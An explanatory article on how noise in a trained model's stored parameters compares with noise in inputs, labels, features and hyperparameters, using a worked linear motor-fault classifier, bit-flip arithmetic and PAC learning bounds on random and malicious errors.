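# Noise in the learned parameters of machine learning models, compared with noisy inputs, labels and hyperparameters

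## Where noise can enter a learned system

A machine learning model is a function whose details come from examples instead of a programmer. People collect the examples, and a training procedure adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the function fits them. A computer stores these numbers and reads them back each time the model makes a prediction. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (Huang, Siegel and Jiang, 2020) puts the usual number of weights in image-recognition networks at millions to hundreds of millions.

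Noise is error in any of the quantities a learned system depends on. A sensor misreads, an annotator picks the wrong answer, an engineer sets a training option badly, or a memory chip returns a wrong digit. Most research on noise in machine learning deals with the data. A smaller literature, much of it by people who design memories and codes, deals with errors that reach the parameters after training. Researchers in this area often argue that parameter errors are the hardest to tolerate, because the model uses the same parameters for every later answer, and that engineers should therefore protect the weights with error-correcting codes (extra check bits that let a computer find and repair a limited number of wrong ones). Judging that argument requires knowing how parameter noise differs from the other kinds, and the distinction is less clear than it first looks.

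### Five points of entry

An error can enter at each step of building and using a learned model. One example is a model that uses two features, vibration and load, to decide whether a factory motor needs repair. Each feature is measured relative to what is normal for that motor. Engineers record the features xᵢ of a number of motors, and a mechanic labels each motor yᵢ (+1 for faulty, −1 for healthy). Someone then sets a hyperparameter λ, which the training procedure does not learn. Here, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Training turns the examples and λ into parameters, θ = A({(xᵢ, yᵢ)}, λ), where A is the training procedure. For a new motor with features x, the computer then evaluates the prediction f(x; θ).

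| Kind of noise | When it enters | In symbols | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute noise | data collection | xᵢ becomes xᵢ′ | training yields a different θ |
| Label noise | data collection | yᵢ becomes yᵢ′ | training yields a different θ |
| Hyperparameter noise | setting up training | λ becomes λ′ | training yields a different θ |
| Parameter noise | after training | θ becomes θ′ = θ + p | the computer evaluates f(x; θ′) |
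| Input noise | use | x becomes x′ | the computer evaluates f(x′; θ) |

Attribute noise comes from ordinary measurement problems in the training data. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) lists sensor noise, acquisition errors and missing features among the causes, and adds that the labels may still be reliable. Input noise has much the same physical causes but appears after training. In *Don't Fear the Bit Flips* (2017), Sala, Kabir and colleagues studied classifiers that learn from clean data and are then applied to features with flipped bits.

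Label noise can cause hyperparameter noise. Engineers usually pick λ by training with several values and comparing the results on held-back examples. If some of those examples have wrong labels, they can choose the wrong λ. *Hyperparameter selection under localized label noise via corrupt validation* offers a selection method for this situation. The method deliberately corrupts the training labels and leaves the test labels unchanged.

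For parameter noise, the table follows *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026), which writes the disturbed model as f(x, w + p), where p is drawn from a known distribution of weight errors.

### One classifier under each kind of error

Let the motor model be linear: it multiplies vibration by one weight and load by another, adds the results, and flags the motor if the score is above zero. Let the training rule be as simple as possible too. It multiplies each example by its label, adds these up, and divides by λ:

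θ = (1/λ) Σ yᵢxᵢ

(This is the exact solution when training rewards scores that agree with the labels and subtracts a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of θ.) For example, a training set might contain two motors. Motor A, with features (1, 0), vibrates more than normal at normal load, and the mechanic calls it faulty. Motor B, with features (−1, 1), runs quietly under heavy load, and the mechanic calls it healthy. With λ = 1, the weights are (1, 0) − (−1, 1) = (2, −1). A new motor with input (1, 1) then scores 2 − 1 = 1, and the model flags it as faulty.

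Suppose the mechanic mislabels motor A as healthy. The weights become (0, −1), and the new motor scores −1. One wrong label has such a large effect only because there are two examples. With a hundred copies of each motor and λ = 100, the clean weights are again (2, −1), and one wrong label on a copy of motor A moves them only to (1.98, −1).

Doubling λ by mistake gives weights (1, −0.5) and a score of 0.5. Under this rule λ scales both weights by the same factor, so every answer stays the same. Under other training rules, a wrong λ can change the ratio between the weights as well as their size.

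Noise can also enter after training, while the model is in use. If the vibration sensor reads 0.2 instead of 1, the input is (0.2, 1), the score is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and the model misses this motor. The next motor still gets the correct score if it is measured correctly. If instead the first stored weight changes from 2 to 0.5, the input (1, 1) scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the model again misses the motor. This error also moves the boundary between "flag" and "pass" for every later motor, from the line where load is twice vibration to the line where load is half of vibration.

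Moving the boundary changes the model's answers only for inputs between the old line and the new one. An input of (1, 0), for example, scores 2 before the error and 0.5 after it, so the model flags that motor either way. The share of answers that change depends on how the inputs are distributed. If both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of all answers change. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions around the origin, about a fifth do. Sala and colleagues call the probability that noise leaves an answer unchanged the "same classification probability". They define it for noisy inputs, but it applies equally well to noisy weights.

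Input noise and parameter noise can be indistinguishable in a single prediction. The score depends on vibration only through the product of the weight and the reading, so a drop in the weight from 2 to 0.4 would have produced the same −0.6 as the bad reading. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (2024) applies this by multiplying weights by random factors during training to imitate corrupted inputs.

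Attribute noise can resemble parameter noise even more closely. If the engineers had recorded motor A's vibration as −0.5 instead of 1, training would have produced the weights (0.5, −1), the same weights as the storage error produced. The two classifiers would be identical but need different remedies. Restoring the correct weights from a backup fixes a storage error, but a recording error requires fixing the data and training again, because the correct weights never existed.

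### What published classifications leave out

Researchers who classify noise mostly consider only noise in the data. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) recognises two types, feature noise and label noise. *Noise Models in Classification* (2022), a review of 72 schemes for adding noise to datasets, found that 75% corrupt labels, 22.2% attributes and 2.8% both. Researchers often divide label noise further by whether the chance of a wrong label is the same for every example, depends on the true label, or depends on the features as well, though *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) cautions that this division is not universally accepted.

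*Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems* (Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson, 2023) defines corruption much more broadly, as any modification of a learning problem, including a change in the loss function or in the set of functions the learner may choose from. A wrong penalty strength would arguably count as corruption under this definition, but the paper's typology covers only changes in the probability distribution of the data.

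Two works list parameters alongside data. *Navigating Noise* (Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) has separate headings for noise in inputs, targets (the labels), activations (a network's intermediate results), weights, gradients and the model as a whole. It covers only noise that engineers add during training to make the finished network generalise better, and expressly excludes natural errors such as wrong labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists what an attacker might control: training data, labels, model parameters, the code of the learning algorithm, and the data a deployed model receives. This list comes closest to the table above, but it covers only deliberate attacks and has no separate entry for hyperparameters. Anyone who wants all five kinds on one list has to assemble it from separate literatures. Few researchers have compared the kinds on equal terms, which limits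 claims about which is worst. Jacobson and colleagues note that many works study corrupted inputs and few study random noise in weights.

### Random and worst-case, momentary and lasting

An error of a given size can do very different amounts of damage depending on how it arises. A random error comes from a probability distribution, and the natural question is how much it hurts on average. A worst-case error is the most damaging one within a size limit. Writing L(θ) for the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, one compares

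the average of L(θ + p) over random p, with the maximum of L(θ + p) over all p no longer than r.

In the motor model, let p have length r = 1. For the input (1, 1), the worst choice of p lowers the score by √2, from 1 to about −0.41, which changes the answer. An error of the same length in a random direction changes that answer only a quarter of the time. The gap grows with the number of weights. In a linear model with a million weights, a random error typically shifts the score by about a thousandth as much as the worst error of the same length.

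The distinction between random and worst-case noise also applies to inputs, labels and every other quantity in the table, so comparing random input noise with worst-case parameter noise proves little about how inputs and parameters differ. For random input noise in a linear model, *Coded Machine Learning*, by Kabir, Sala and colleagues, derives the expected squared error of the score as Σ θⱼ²σⱼ², where σⱼ² is the variance of the noise on feature j. With weights (2, −1), noise on the vibration reading therefore adds four times as much expected squared error as equal noise on the load reading. Researchers use worst-case analysis partly because they may not know how likely different errors are. *CodeNet* (2019), a scheme for training neural networks on unreliable processors, uses both a probabilistic model and a worst-case model, and reserves the worst-case model for situations where it is hard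 to put probabilities on the errors.

Hardware faults also differ in how long they last. *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning systems, divides them into transient faults, which pass, permanent faults, which require a replacement part, and intermittent faults. A transient cause can still leave a lasting error. For example, a particle that strikes a memory cell can flip a bit, which stays wrong until a new write corrects it. Some cells cannot hold the correct value at all. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) studies such "stuck-at" faults, in which a weight stays fixed at zero or one, and distinguishes these random failures from errors that an attacker chooses.

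Input noise is usually momentary and parameter noise lasting, but a badly calibrated sensor also repeats its error. If the vibration sensor always reads 0.8 too low, every score falls by 1.6 and the boundary shifts sideways for all later motors, just as the weight error tilted it for all of them.

### Where parameter noise comes from

Radiation, retention failures and low-voltage operation corrupt bits in memory, and *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists all three among the hazards for AI hardware. Analog accelerators, which store each weight as the electrical conductance of a device, suffer from circuit noise, manufacturing variation and drift over time. Rounding moves a weight to the nearest value available in a shorter format. For example, in an 8-bit format spanning −1 to 1, 0.3 becomes 38/127,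 or about 0.2992. Weights can also be altered deliberately, and *AFarePart* (2025), a study of fault-tolerant chips for small devices, lists tampering as a cause of weight faults, along with memory corruption and transmission noise.

These sources of noise require different mathematics. Rounding error is small and known in advance, so engineers can test the rounded model before they release it. Analog error is also usually small, but it affects every weight. Jacobson and colleagues model it as Gaussian noise whose size grows with the largest weight in each group, because the weights have to fit into the device's limited range of conductances. Multiplying all the weights by ten would gain nothing, since the noise would grow with them. Digital memory faults leave most weights exactly right but may make a few very wrong.

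### How a bit flip changes a weight

The reason lies in how computers write numbers. The common 32-bit floating-point format splits a number into one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and reads them as

w = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

Huang and colleagues give the example of a weight with sign 0, exponent 01111000 (120 in decimal) and a fraction of 011 followed by zeros. Its value is 2⁻⁷ × 1.375 = 0.0107421875. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

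The second format is fixed-point, which represents a number as a sign bit followed by a plain binary magnitude, multiplied by a scale factor. With 8 bits and a scale of 1, the pattern 10010011 stands for −19.

| Stored weight | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0107421875 (32-bit floating point) | top exponent bit | about 3.7 × 10³⁶ |
| | second exponent bit | about 5.8 × 10⁻²² |
| | lowest exponent bit | 0.021484375 |
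| | lowest fraction bit | higher by about 10⁻⁹ |
| −19 (8-bit sign and magnitude) | sign bit | 19 |
| | top magnitude bit | −83 |
| | lowest magnitude bit | −18 |

In the 8-bit format, no flip can push a weight outside the range −127 to 127. Floating-point formats allow larger jumps, whose size depends on the number of exponent bits. The 16-bit format BF16 has eight exponent bits, as many as the 32-bit format, and flipping the highest one can raise a small weight to about 10³⁶. The older FP16 has five, and the same flip turns 0.0107421875 into 704.

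The direction of the flip matters as much as its position. Any weight smaller than 2 in size has a 0 in the top exponent bit, so flipping that bit makes the weight far larger. The motor model's second weight, −1, becomes minus infinity. Its first weight, 2, has a 1 in that bit, so the same flip turns it into 0.

Mubarik and colleagues saw the same steep pattern in experiments on 16 models. Flipping the lowest fraction bits changed task performance by less than 1%, while flipping exponent bits made performance collapse. They placed most of these errors in a network's intermediate results, not in its stored weights, so the experiments are better evidence for the arithmetic of the number formats than for the effects of weight noise.

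The bit error rate is the probability p that a stored bit is wrong when the computer reads it. The standard model is the binary symmetric channel, in which each bit flips independently with probability p, whether it is a 0 or a 1. A particular pattern of k wrong bits among n then has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Sala and colleagues apply this channel to input features, and Huang and colleagues apply it to the bits of weights. A seemingly low rate can affect many weights. At p = 1%, one of the rates Huang and colleagues test, a 32-bit weight has a 0.99³² ≈ 72% chance of having no wrong bits, so more than a quarter of the weights contain at least one. For 8-bit weights, the share is about 8%.

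Real memories violate both assumptions of the channel. One particle strike can flip two or three neighbouring bits at once, a case Mubarik and colleagues test separately. A stuck cell also causes errors in only one direction. For a weight smaller than 2, a top exponent bit stuck at 0 does no harm because 0 is the correct value. If that bit is stuck at 1, it ruins the weight for as long as the cell stays in use.

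## What theory shows about noisy data and noisy hyperparameters

In the motor example, one wrong label out of two reversed a prediction, while one out of two hundred barely changed the weights. More data helps even when the share of wrong labels stays the same. Suppose the mechanic gets each label wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. The noisy label then averages (1 − 2η)yᵢ, because it equals yᵢ with probability 1 − η and −yᵢ with probability η. The weights are a sum over the labels, so they average (1 − 2η) times their clean values. At η = 0.4, the clean weights (2, −1) shrink on average to (0.4, −0.2), which leaves the predictions unchanged because the boundary is the same.

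The weights learned from any particular set of labels vary around this average. For the input (1, 1), motor B's label has no effect on the score, so the model errs only if at least half the labels on copies of motor A are wrong. The chance of that is 40% with one copy, about 3% with 100 copies, and less than one in a billion with 1,000. The systematic part of the sum grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number, because random errors partly cancel.

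### Wrong labels

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) turned this intuition into a general theorem. Their learner has a list of N candidate rules, one of which is correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must find a rule that is wrong on less than a fraction ε of new examples. Learning theorists call this "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. With clean labels, the learner can choose any rule that agrees with every example. A single wrong label may leave no such rule, so their learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

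This works because random noise keeps the rules in order. A rule that is wrong on a fraction d of examples disagrees with a noisy label in two cases: the rule is wrong and the label right, or the rule is right and the label wrong. Its disagreement rate is therefore

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

For the correct rule d = 0, so the rate is η. Any rule with an error of ε or more disagrees at least ε(1 − 2η) more often. Detecting a gap of that size takes a number of examples proportional to one over its square, and the standard bound is

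m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

For 1,000 rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 2,100 examples at η = 0 and about 53,000 at η = 0.4, or 25 times as many. The factor is 1.6 at η = 0.1 and 2,500 at η = 0.49. These are upper bounds, and the one for η = 0 is loose, because about 100 examples are enough when the labels are known to be clean.

The learner does not have to know η in advance if it is below one half. The correct rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, and every other rule disagrees with at least that many, so the lowest disagreement rate on the list is an estimate of η. Computing time is a more serious obstacle. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete (so no fast general method is likely to exist), even for rules that only require certain features to be present. They also found a fast method that avoids this search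 for some families of rules, including that one.

The theorem also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Angluin and Laird give an example with two types of case, both truly positive, that make up 10% and 90% of the data. Annotators mislabel the rare type 60% of the time and the common type 48% of the time. The correct rule then disagrees with 49.2% of all labels, still fewer than half, but a rule that calls the rare type negative disagrees with only 47.2%, so more data would make the learner more likely to choose the wrong rule.

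Label noise can mislead a learner when wrong labels outnumber right ones for a rare type of example. If every type has an error rate of at most η, and η is below one half, the correct rule still has the fewest expected disagreements with the labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* uses this setting to study an adversary who gets the chance to change each label with probability η, and finds that learning is no harder than under random noise. The adversary can at most flip every label it gets the chance to change, which random noise already does.

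### Malicious errors in whole examples

An adversary who can change the features as well is far more dangerous. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study a learner whose every example has a probability η of being an arbitrary fabrication. They chose this worst-case model partly with hardware in mind, since hardware errors may be rare but can mangle data unpredictably when they occur. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε unless

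η < ε/(1 + ε).

For ε = 0.1, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. This limit holds for any amount of data and computing time, and for almost any family of rules.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Suppose there are four types of motor, P, Q, R and S. Types P and Q are faulty under rule 1, and types Q and R are faulty under rule 2. Under either rule, 90% of faulty motors are type Q and the other 10% are the second faulty type. The adversary replaces one in eleven of the motors reported as faulty with a motor of type R if rule 1 is true, or type P if rule 2 is true.

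| Motors reported as faulty | If rule 1 is true | If rule 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Type P | 9.1%, genuine | 9.1%, planted |
| Type Q | 81.8%, genuine | 81.8%, genuine |
| Type R | 9.1%, planted | 9.1%, genuine |

The adversary does the reverse with the healthy motors. The frequencies in the data are then the same in both situations, so the learner can only guess which rule is true. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies 10% of the faulty motors and 10% of the healthy ones.

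Random label noise therefore makes a good rule harder to learn, whereas malicious noise can prevent a learner from finding one at all. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), learners can often overcome random label noise at any fixed rate below one half, but in several adversarial models the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on the error. The limits are tighter still when an attacker corrupts training data to spoil one particular prediction. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) derives an unavoidable extra error of about √(dη), where d measures how flexible the family of rules is and η is the fraction of the data corrupted. Ignoring constants and logarithms, corrupting 0.1% of the data when d = 10 would add an error of about 10%. Only a learner that makes random choices can keep the extra error this low, because an attacker can drive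 a deterministic learner's error close to 100%.

### Errors in the features of training examples

Random attribute noise can be as mild as random label noise or nearly as harmful as malicious noise, depending on how it is spread over the features. *Can PAC learning algorithms tolerate random attribute noise?* (Goldman and Sloan, 1995) considers yes/no features and rules that require every feature in a chosen set to be present. If noise flips every feature with the same probability, the paper's algorithm learns such rules at any noise rate below one half, without knowing the rate. If each feature has its own unknown rate, no algorithm can tolerate more than a very small amount of noise. *Uniform-Distribution Attribute Noise Learnability* (Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon, 2001) gives the limit as 2ε, where ε is the error rate allowed in the learned rule.

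This limit arises because different rules can produce the same noisy data. Suppose each motor has a vibration alarm and a heat alarm. Each is on for half of all motors, and the two agree on 80% of them. In one case, a motor is faulty exactly when its vibration alarm is on, but the vibration record is wrong 20% of the time. In the other, the heat alarm determines the fault and the heat record is wrong 20% of the time. In both cases, each recorded alarm matches the label on 80% of motors, independently of the other alarm, so no amount of data is enough to distinguish the cases. The two rules disagree on 20% of motors, so any learned rule is wrong on at least 10% of motors in at least one case.

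Equal noise rates would break the tie, because the alarm that determines the label would match the label more often than the other alarm would. The tie would also break if the learner knew the rates. Bshouty and colleagues report that Decatur and Gennaro found efficient algorithms for simple families of rules when the learner knows the separate rates or an upper bound on them.

Even when the noise rate is known and the same for every feature, noise makes a rule harder to learn if the rule depends on many features at once. Parity is an extreme case. Its label depends on whether the number of active features is odd or even, so one wrong feature reverses the answer. Bshouty and colleagues show that, when all combinations of features are equally common, a wrong feature has the same effect on the data as evaluating the rule at the wrong point. For a parity of k features, each wrong with probability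 p, this amounts to random label noise at rate η = (1 − (1 − 2p)ᵏ)/2. With 20 features and p = 10%, the rate is 49.4%, and Angluin and Laird's factor 1/(1 − 2η)² rises from 1.6 for a single feature to about 7,500.

In *List Learning with Attribute Noise*, Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues (2020) place attribute noise between label noise and malicious noise in difficulty. Because the noise can leave the correct rule ambiguous, they let the learner return a short list of candidates, at least one of which must be accurate. This works for rules that need only a few features to be present, under an assumption about how the features are distributed. For parities and majority votes, the list would have to grow exponentially with the number of features.

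These limits apply to the demanding goal of recovering the rule that holds for correctly measured features. Cheraghchi and colleagues point out that a system that will always use the same faulty sensors only has to predict labels from noisy readings, so a label-noise model may be enough. In the two-alarm example, either recorded alarm predicts the label with 80% accuracy in both worlds. Experiments also do not always follow the theoretical ranking. Angluin and Laird cite a 1986 study by Quinlan in which label errors generally did more damage than attribute errors.

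Neural networks trained on images can tolerate far more attribute noise than the worst-case theorems might suggest. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, small networks learned to recognise handwritten digits, Japanese characters or items of clothing from corrupted images with correct labels. The experimenters replaced each training pixel with a random value with probability p, then tested the networks on clean images. At p = 0.75, when people can hardly recognise the pictures, accuracy was about 80–90% on digits and 70–80% on the other two datasets. At p = 0.8, it was about 70% or more on all three. Accuracy remained well above the 10% expected from guessing even when p exceeded 0.9, and fell to that level only as p approached 1.

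The explanation is again averaging. When nearly all pixels are noise, a single image carries almost no information, but the average of thousands of images from one class still contains a faint copy of the true class average. The study's mathematical analysis, which treats very wide networks near p = 1, shows that training reduces to comparing a new image with these class averages. (The motor model's training rule does much the same, since it adds up the faulty examples and subtracts the healthy ones.) The predicted signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to

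(1 − p)² × (number of features) × (examples per class).

Going from 80% to 90% corruption therefore takes four times as many examples to keep the same ratio. The data needed grows with one over the square of the share of the signal that survives, which is 1 − p here and 1 − 2η in the label-noise formula.

This result is consistent with Goldman and Sloan. Every pixel in the experiment had the same noise rate, and images have hundreds of pixels that carry overlapping information about the class. A dataset with a few features of unknown and unequal reliability has neither advantage.

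### Why correcting the loss works for labels only

Iacovissi and colleagues give a more general account of how labels and features differ. They describe a corruption as a Markov kernel, which assigns each true value a probability distribution over the values the learner might observe. They ask what change to a clean learning problem would have the same effect as the corruption.

For random label flips, the change is confined to the loss. If ℓ(s, y) is the loss for giving score s to an example with label y, the average loss under noise is

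(1 − η)ℓ(s, y) + ηℓ(s, −y).

The score s is the same in both terms, because the model still sees the correct features. Engineers who know η can therefore cancel the noise by training with a corrected loss,

[(1 − η)ℓ(s, y) − ηℓ(s, −y)] / (1 − 2η),

whose average over the random flips is exactly the clean loss. In the motor model, the correction simply divides the weights by 1 − 2η, which restores the average from (0.4, −0.2) to (2, −1). It also magnifies the random scatter by the same factor, so it does not remove the need for more data.

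Attribute noise changes the score, because a motor with true features x appears in the training data with features x′, and the loss applies to f(x′) instead of f(x). Averaged over the noise, each candidate function acts on the clean features like a blurred version of itself. In the typology, the corruption affects the hypothesis class (the set of functions the learner can choose from) as well as the loss. Iacovissi and colleagues prove that the classical form of loss correction cannot fully undo this. They show that attribute noise needs a different kind of remedy, but they don't measure how much more harm it does.

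### Noisy inputs as a penalty on weights

The image study also corrupted the test images, and found that networks did best when the noise in training roughly matched the noise in use. Clean training data was not the best preparation for noisy inputs. A linear model shows why. Let the model predict θ·x, and add to every feature independent Gaussian noise e with mean 0 and variance σ². The squared error for one example is then

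(y − θ·(x + e))² = (y − θ·x)² − 2(y − θ·x)(θ·e) + (θ·e)².

Averaged over the noise, the middle term vanishes because e has mean 0. The last term averages to σ²Σθⱼ², which is the formula of Kabir and colleagues with equal noise on every feature. The expected error is therefore

(y − θ·x)² + σ²‖θ‖².

Over n examples, the extra term is nσ²‖θ‖². This is the ridge regression penalty on large weights, λ‖θ‖², with λ = nσ². *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes that the match is exact for linear regression. Large weights magnify noise in the inputs, so training on noisy inputs makes the weights smaller.

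For neural networks, adding input noise is only approximately equivalent to adding a regularisation penalty, and only when the noise is small. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) showed that this penalty falls on the network's sensitivity to its inputs. One part of the penalty involves second derivatives and can become arbitrarily negative, which is a problem if engineers minimise it directly. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) explains that this part vanishes when the network already fits its training data, leaving a penalty that favours functions that are nearly flat around each example.

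Such training reduces the damage from input noise, but often only slightly. Suppose the true relation is y = x, x has variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.1. A model with weight 1 has an expected squared error of 0.1. The best weight for noisy inputs is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, which gives an error of 0.091. More training data cannot reduce a linear model's expected error below this, because each new input has its own noise and is measured only once. Averaging several independent readings of the same motor would reduce that noise.

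Adversarial inputs are the worst case of input noise. An attacker who may change each feature by up to r can shift a linear score by up to r(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …) by pushing every feature in the most harmful direction. With weights (2, −1), the input (1, 1) has a score of 1, and changing both features by just over a third can reverse its sign. Iacovissi and colleagues list such attacks as a corruption of the features. Label-noise theorems don't cover them, because the attacker acts after training has ended.

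### Errors in hyperparameters

A wrong hyperparameter affects the model only through training, and training can absorb some of the error. The implicit function theorem, a standard result of calculus, gives the amount. Suppose training minimises L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖². At the minimum the slope is zero:

∇L(θ) + λθ = 0.

If λ changes by a small amount dλ, the weights must move by some dθ that keeps the slope at zero. Writing H for the matrix of second derivatives of L, this requires

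(H + λI)dθ + θ dλ = 0, and so dθ/dλ = −(H + λI)⁻¹θ.

For a single weight, H is a number h, the curvature of the loss, and a 1% rise in λ lowers the weight by about λ/(h + λ) per cent. When the data determine the weight firmly, h is much larger than λ and the weight hardly changes. When the loss has no curvature, the weight falls by about 1%. The motor model's loss has no curvature, so doubling λ halved its weights.

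In one-dimensional ridge regression, the trained weight is w = Σxy/(Σx² + λ). Suppose Σxy = Σx² = 100. With λ = 10 the weight is 100/110 ≈ 0.909, and with λ = 11 it is 100/111 ≈ 0.901, so a 10% error in λ changes the weight by about 0.9%. A 10% error in the stored weight stays a 10% error because no training step follows to correct it.

The example makes errors in hyperparameters look less harmful than they can be, because its penalty is weak compared with the data. If λ were 1,000, a 10% increase would lower the weight by 8.3%. Mistakes in λ are also usually larger than 10%. Engineers often try values that differ by factors of ten, and choosing 100 instead of 10 lowers the weight from 0.909 to 0.5, a drop of 45%. However, the formula does guarantee that, for this penalty and any smooth convex (bowl-shaped) loss, a small percentage error in λ never produces a larger percentage error in the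 weights.

The guarantee does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Where the loss curves downward, h is negative, and if h + λ is close to zero, a tiny change in λ can move the weights a long way. The minimum that training had found may even disappear, and training then ends somewhere else. The theorem describes only small movements of a minimum that persists.

Errors in λ can also come from the measurements that engineers use to choose it. On 1,000 held-back examples, a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point. Such a test may easily rank two settings in the wrong order if their true accuracies differ by 0.2 points, but choosing the worse one lowers accuracy by only that amount. Random errors in the held-back labels make settings harder to compare because they multiply every expected gap by 1 − 2η, as in Angluin and Laird's formula,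 but they leave the expected order unchanged. At η = 0.2, a true difference of 3 points appears as 1.8 points. Wrong labels concentrated in one region of the data can reverse the order, and a larger test set with the same flaw would not help.

Some settings have thresholds beyond which training fails. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the weight against the slope by a step proportional to the learning rate α. In the ridge example with λ = 10, the curvature of the whole objective is 110, so each step multiplies the distance from the best weight by 1 − 110α. At α = 0.018 this factor is −0.98. The weight overshoots at every step but gets closer to the best value, and almost no error remains after 1,000 steps. At α = 0.0184, about 2% higher, the factor is −1.024, and the distance grows about 20 billion times over 1,000 steps. A small error in the learning rate therefore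 has no effect on the final weight if the rate stays below the threshold and training runs long enough. If the rate exceeds the threshold, training produces no usable model, but the engineer can detect the failure during training because the loss rises.

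## Why parameter noise is treated as the hardest case

In the motor example, a faulty reading and a faulty weight could lead to the same wrong score. More generally, if the features of a linear model carry an error η and its weights an error δ, the score becomes

(w + δ)·(x + η) = w·x + w·η + δ·x + δ·η.

Input noise contributes w·η, parameter noise contributes δ·x, and the last term, δ·η, is negligible when both errors are small. This symmetry is the main objection to the view that parameter noise is the hardest kind. Anyone who holds that view must justify it by something outside the formula, such as how long the errors last or how many layers they pass through.

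### How far the symmetry goes

If every weight in the motor model has an independent 10% error, every term wᵢxᵢ is wrong by 10%. Independent 10% errors in the features have the same effect.

For errors of equal absolute size, whether input noise or weight noise does more harm depends on the units of the features. With weights (2, −1) and input (1, 1), independent noise of variance σ² on each feature gives the score a variance of 5σ². The same noise on each weight gives 2σ², so input noise does more harm. If both features were in units ten times smaller, the input would be (10, 10), and weights of (0.2, −0.1) would give the same predictions. But input noise would then add a variance of 0.05σ² and weight noise 200σ², so weight noise would do more harm.

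Neural networks allow a similar rescaling inside the model. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) gives the example of a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The paper therefore limits the error in each layer to a fraction of the size of that layer's weights. Without a rule like this, the claim that weights tolerate less noise than inputs means little.

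The symmetry also covers lost values, because setting an input to zero has the same effect as setting its weight to zero. Raviv, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CodNN*, studied neurons that take inputs of +1 or −1 and give a yes/no answer. They showed that without added redundancy, every such neuron has at least one input whose loss can cause a wrong answer, unless the neuron always gives the same answer. This is because some two sets of inputs must differ in only one value but receive different answers. If that value is lost, the two sets look identical, and the neuron gets one of them wrong.

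Training experiments partly support the symmetry. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, trained networks to keep their loss low even at the worst nearby weights. These networks reached 25.4% accuracy on adversarial inputs, compared with 3.4% after ordinary training and 52–58% after training directly on adversarial inputs. *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* proves that, under smoothness assumptions, the loss under multiplicative weight errors bounds the loss under input corruption. However, *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that training against large weight errors made networks less robust to adversarial inputs.

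The match is imperfect partly because weight errors can change a layer's scores in more ways than input errors can. In a layer with 10 features and 100 neurons, an input error can change the 100 scores only through the 10 features, while weight errors can shift each neuron's score separately. Weight errors can therefore produce intermediate results that no input could.

### A view more often implied than stated

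Few researchers explicitly rank parameter noise as the hardest kind. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call parameters a source of vulnerability "of equal importance" to input data. In *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021) describe defences against the two vulnerabilities as "exact counterparts".

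The way engineers store models implies the stronger view. Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017), in *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*, note that people conventionally assume a trained network's parameters are free of errors, because error-correcting codes repair the memory. Engineers who work with cheap sensors or crowdsourced labels can't assume the same of their data.

Research on adversarial training comes closest to arguing explicitly that parameter noise is the hardest case. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* calls an input error a "local" worst case, because an attacker chooses it for one example, and a weight error a "global" one, because it affects the loss on all examples. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, add that weight errors are awkward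 to train against because the training procedure adjusts the same numbers that the imagined attacker disturbs.

The case for the stronger view rests on five separate claims, some much better supported than others. A weight error affects every query. It comes too late for more data to average it out. One flipped bit can make it enormous, it can grow as it passes through the layers, and nothing inside the model reveals it.

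### One error for every query

Suppose 1,000 factories each run a copy of the motor model on 1,000 motors. If 1% of the readings are faulty, and a faulty reading reverses the answer half the time, each factory gets about five wrong answers. If instead 1% of the factories have a corrupted weight that reverses half of all answers, ten factories get about 500 wrong answers each and the other 990 get none. The total is about 5,000 in both scenarios, so the persistence of the corrupted weight concentrates the errors in a few factories without adding to them.

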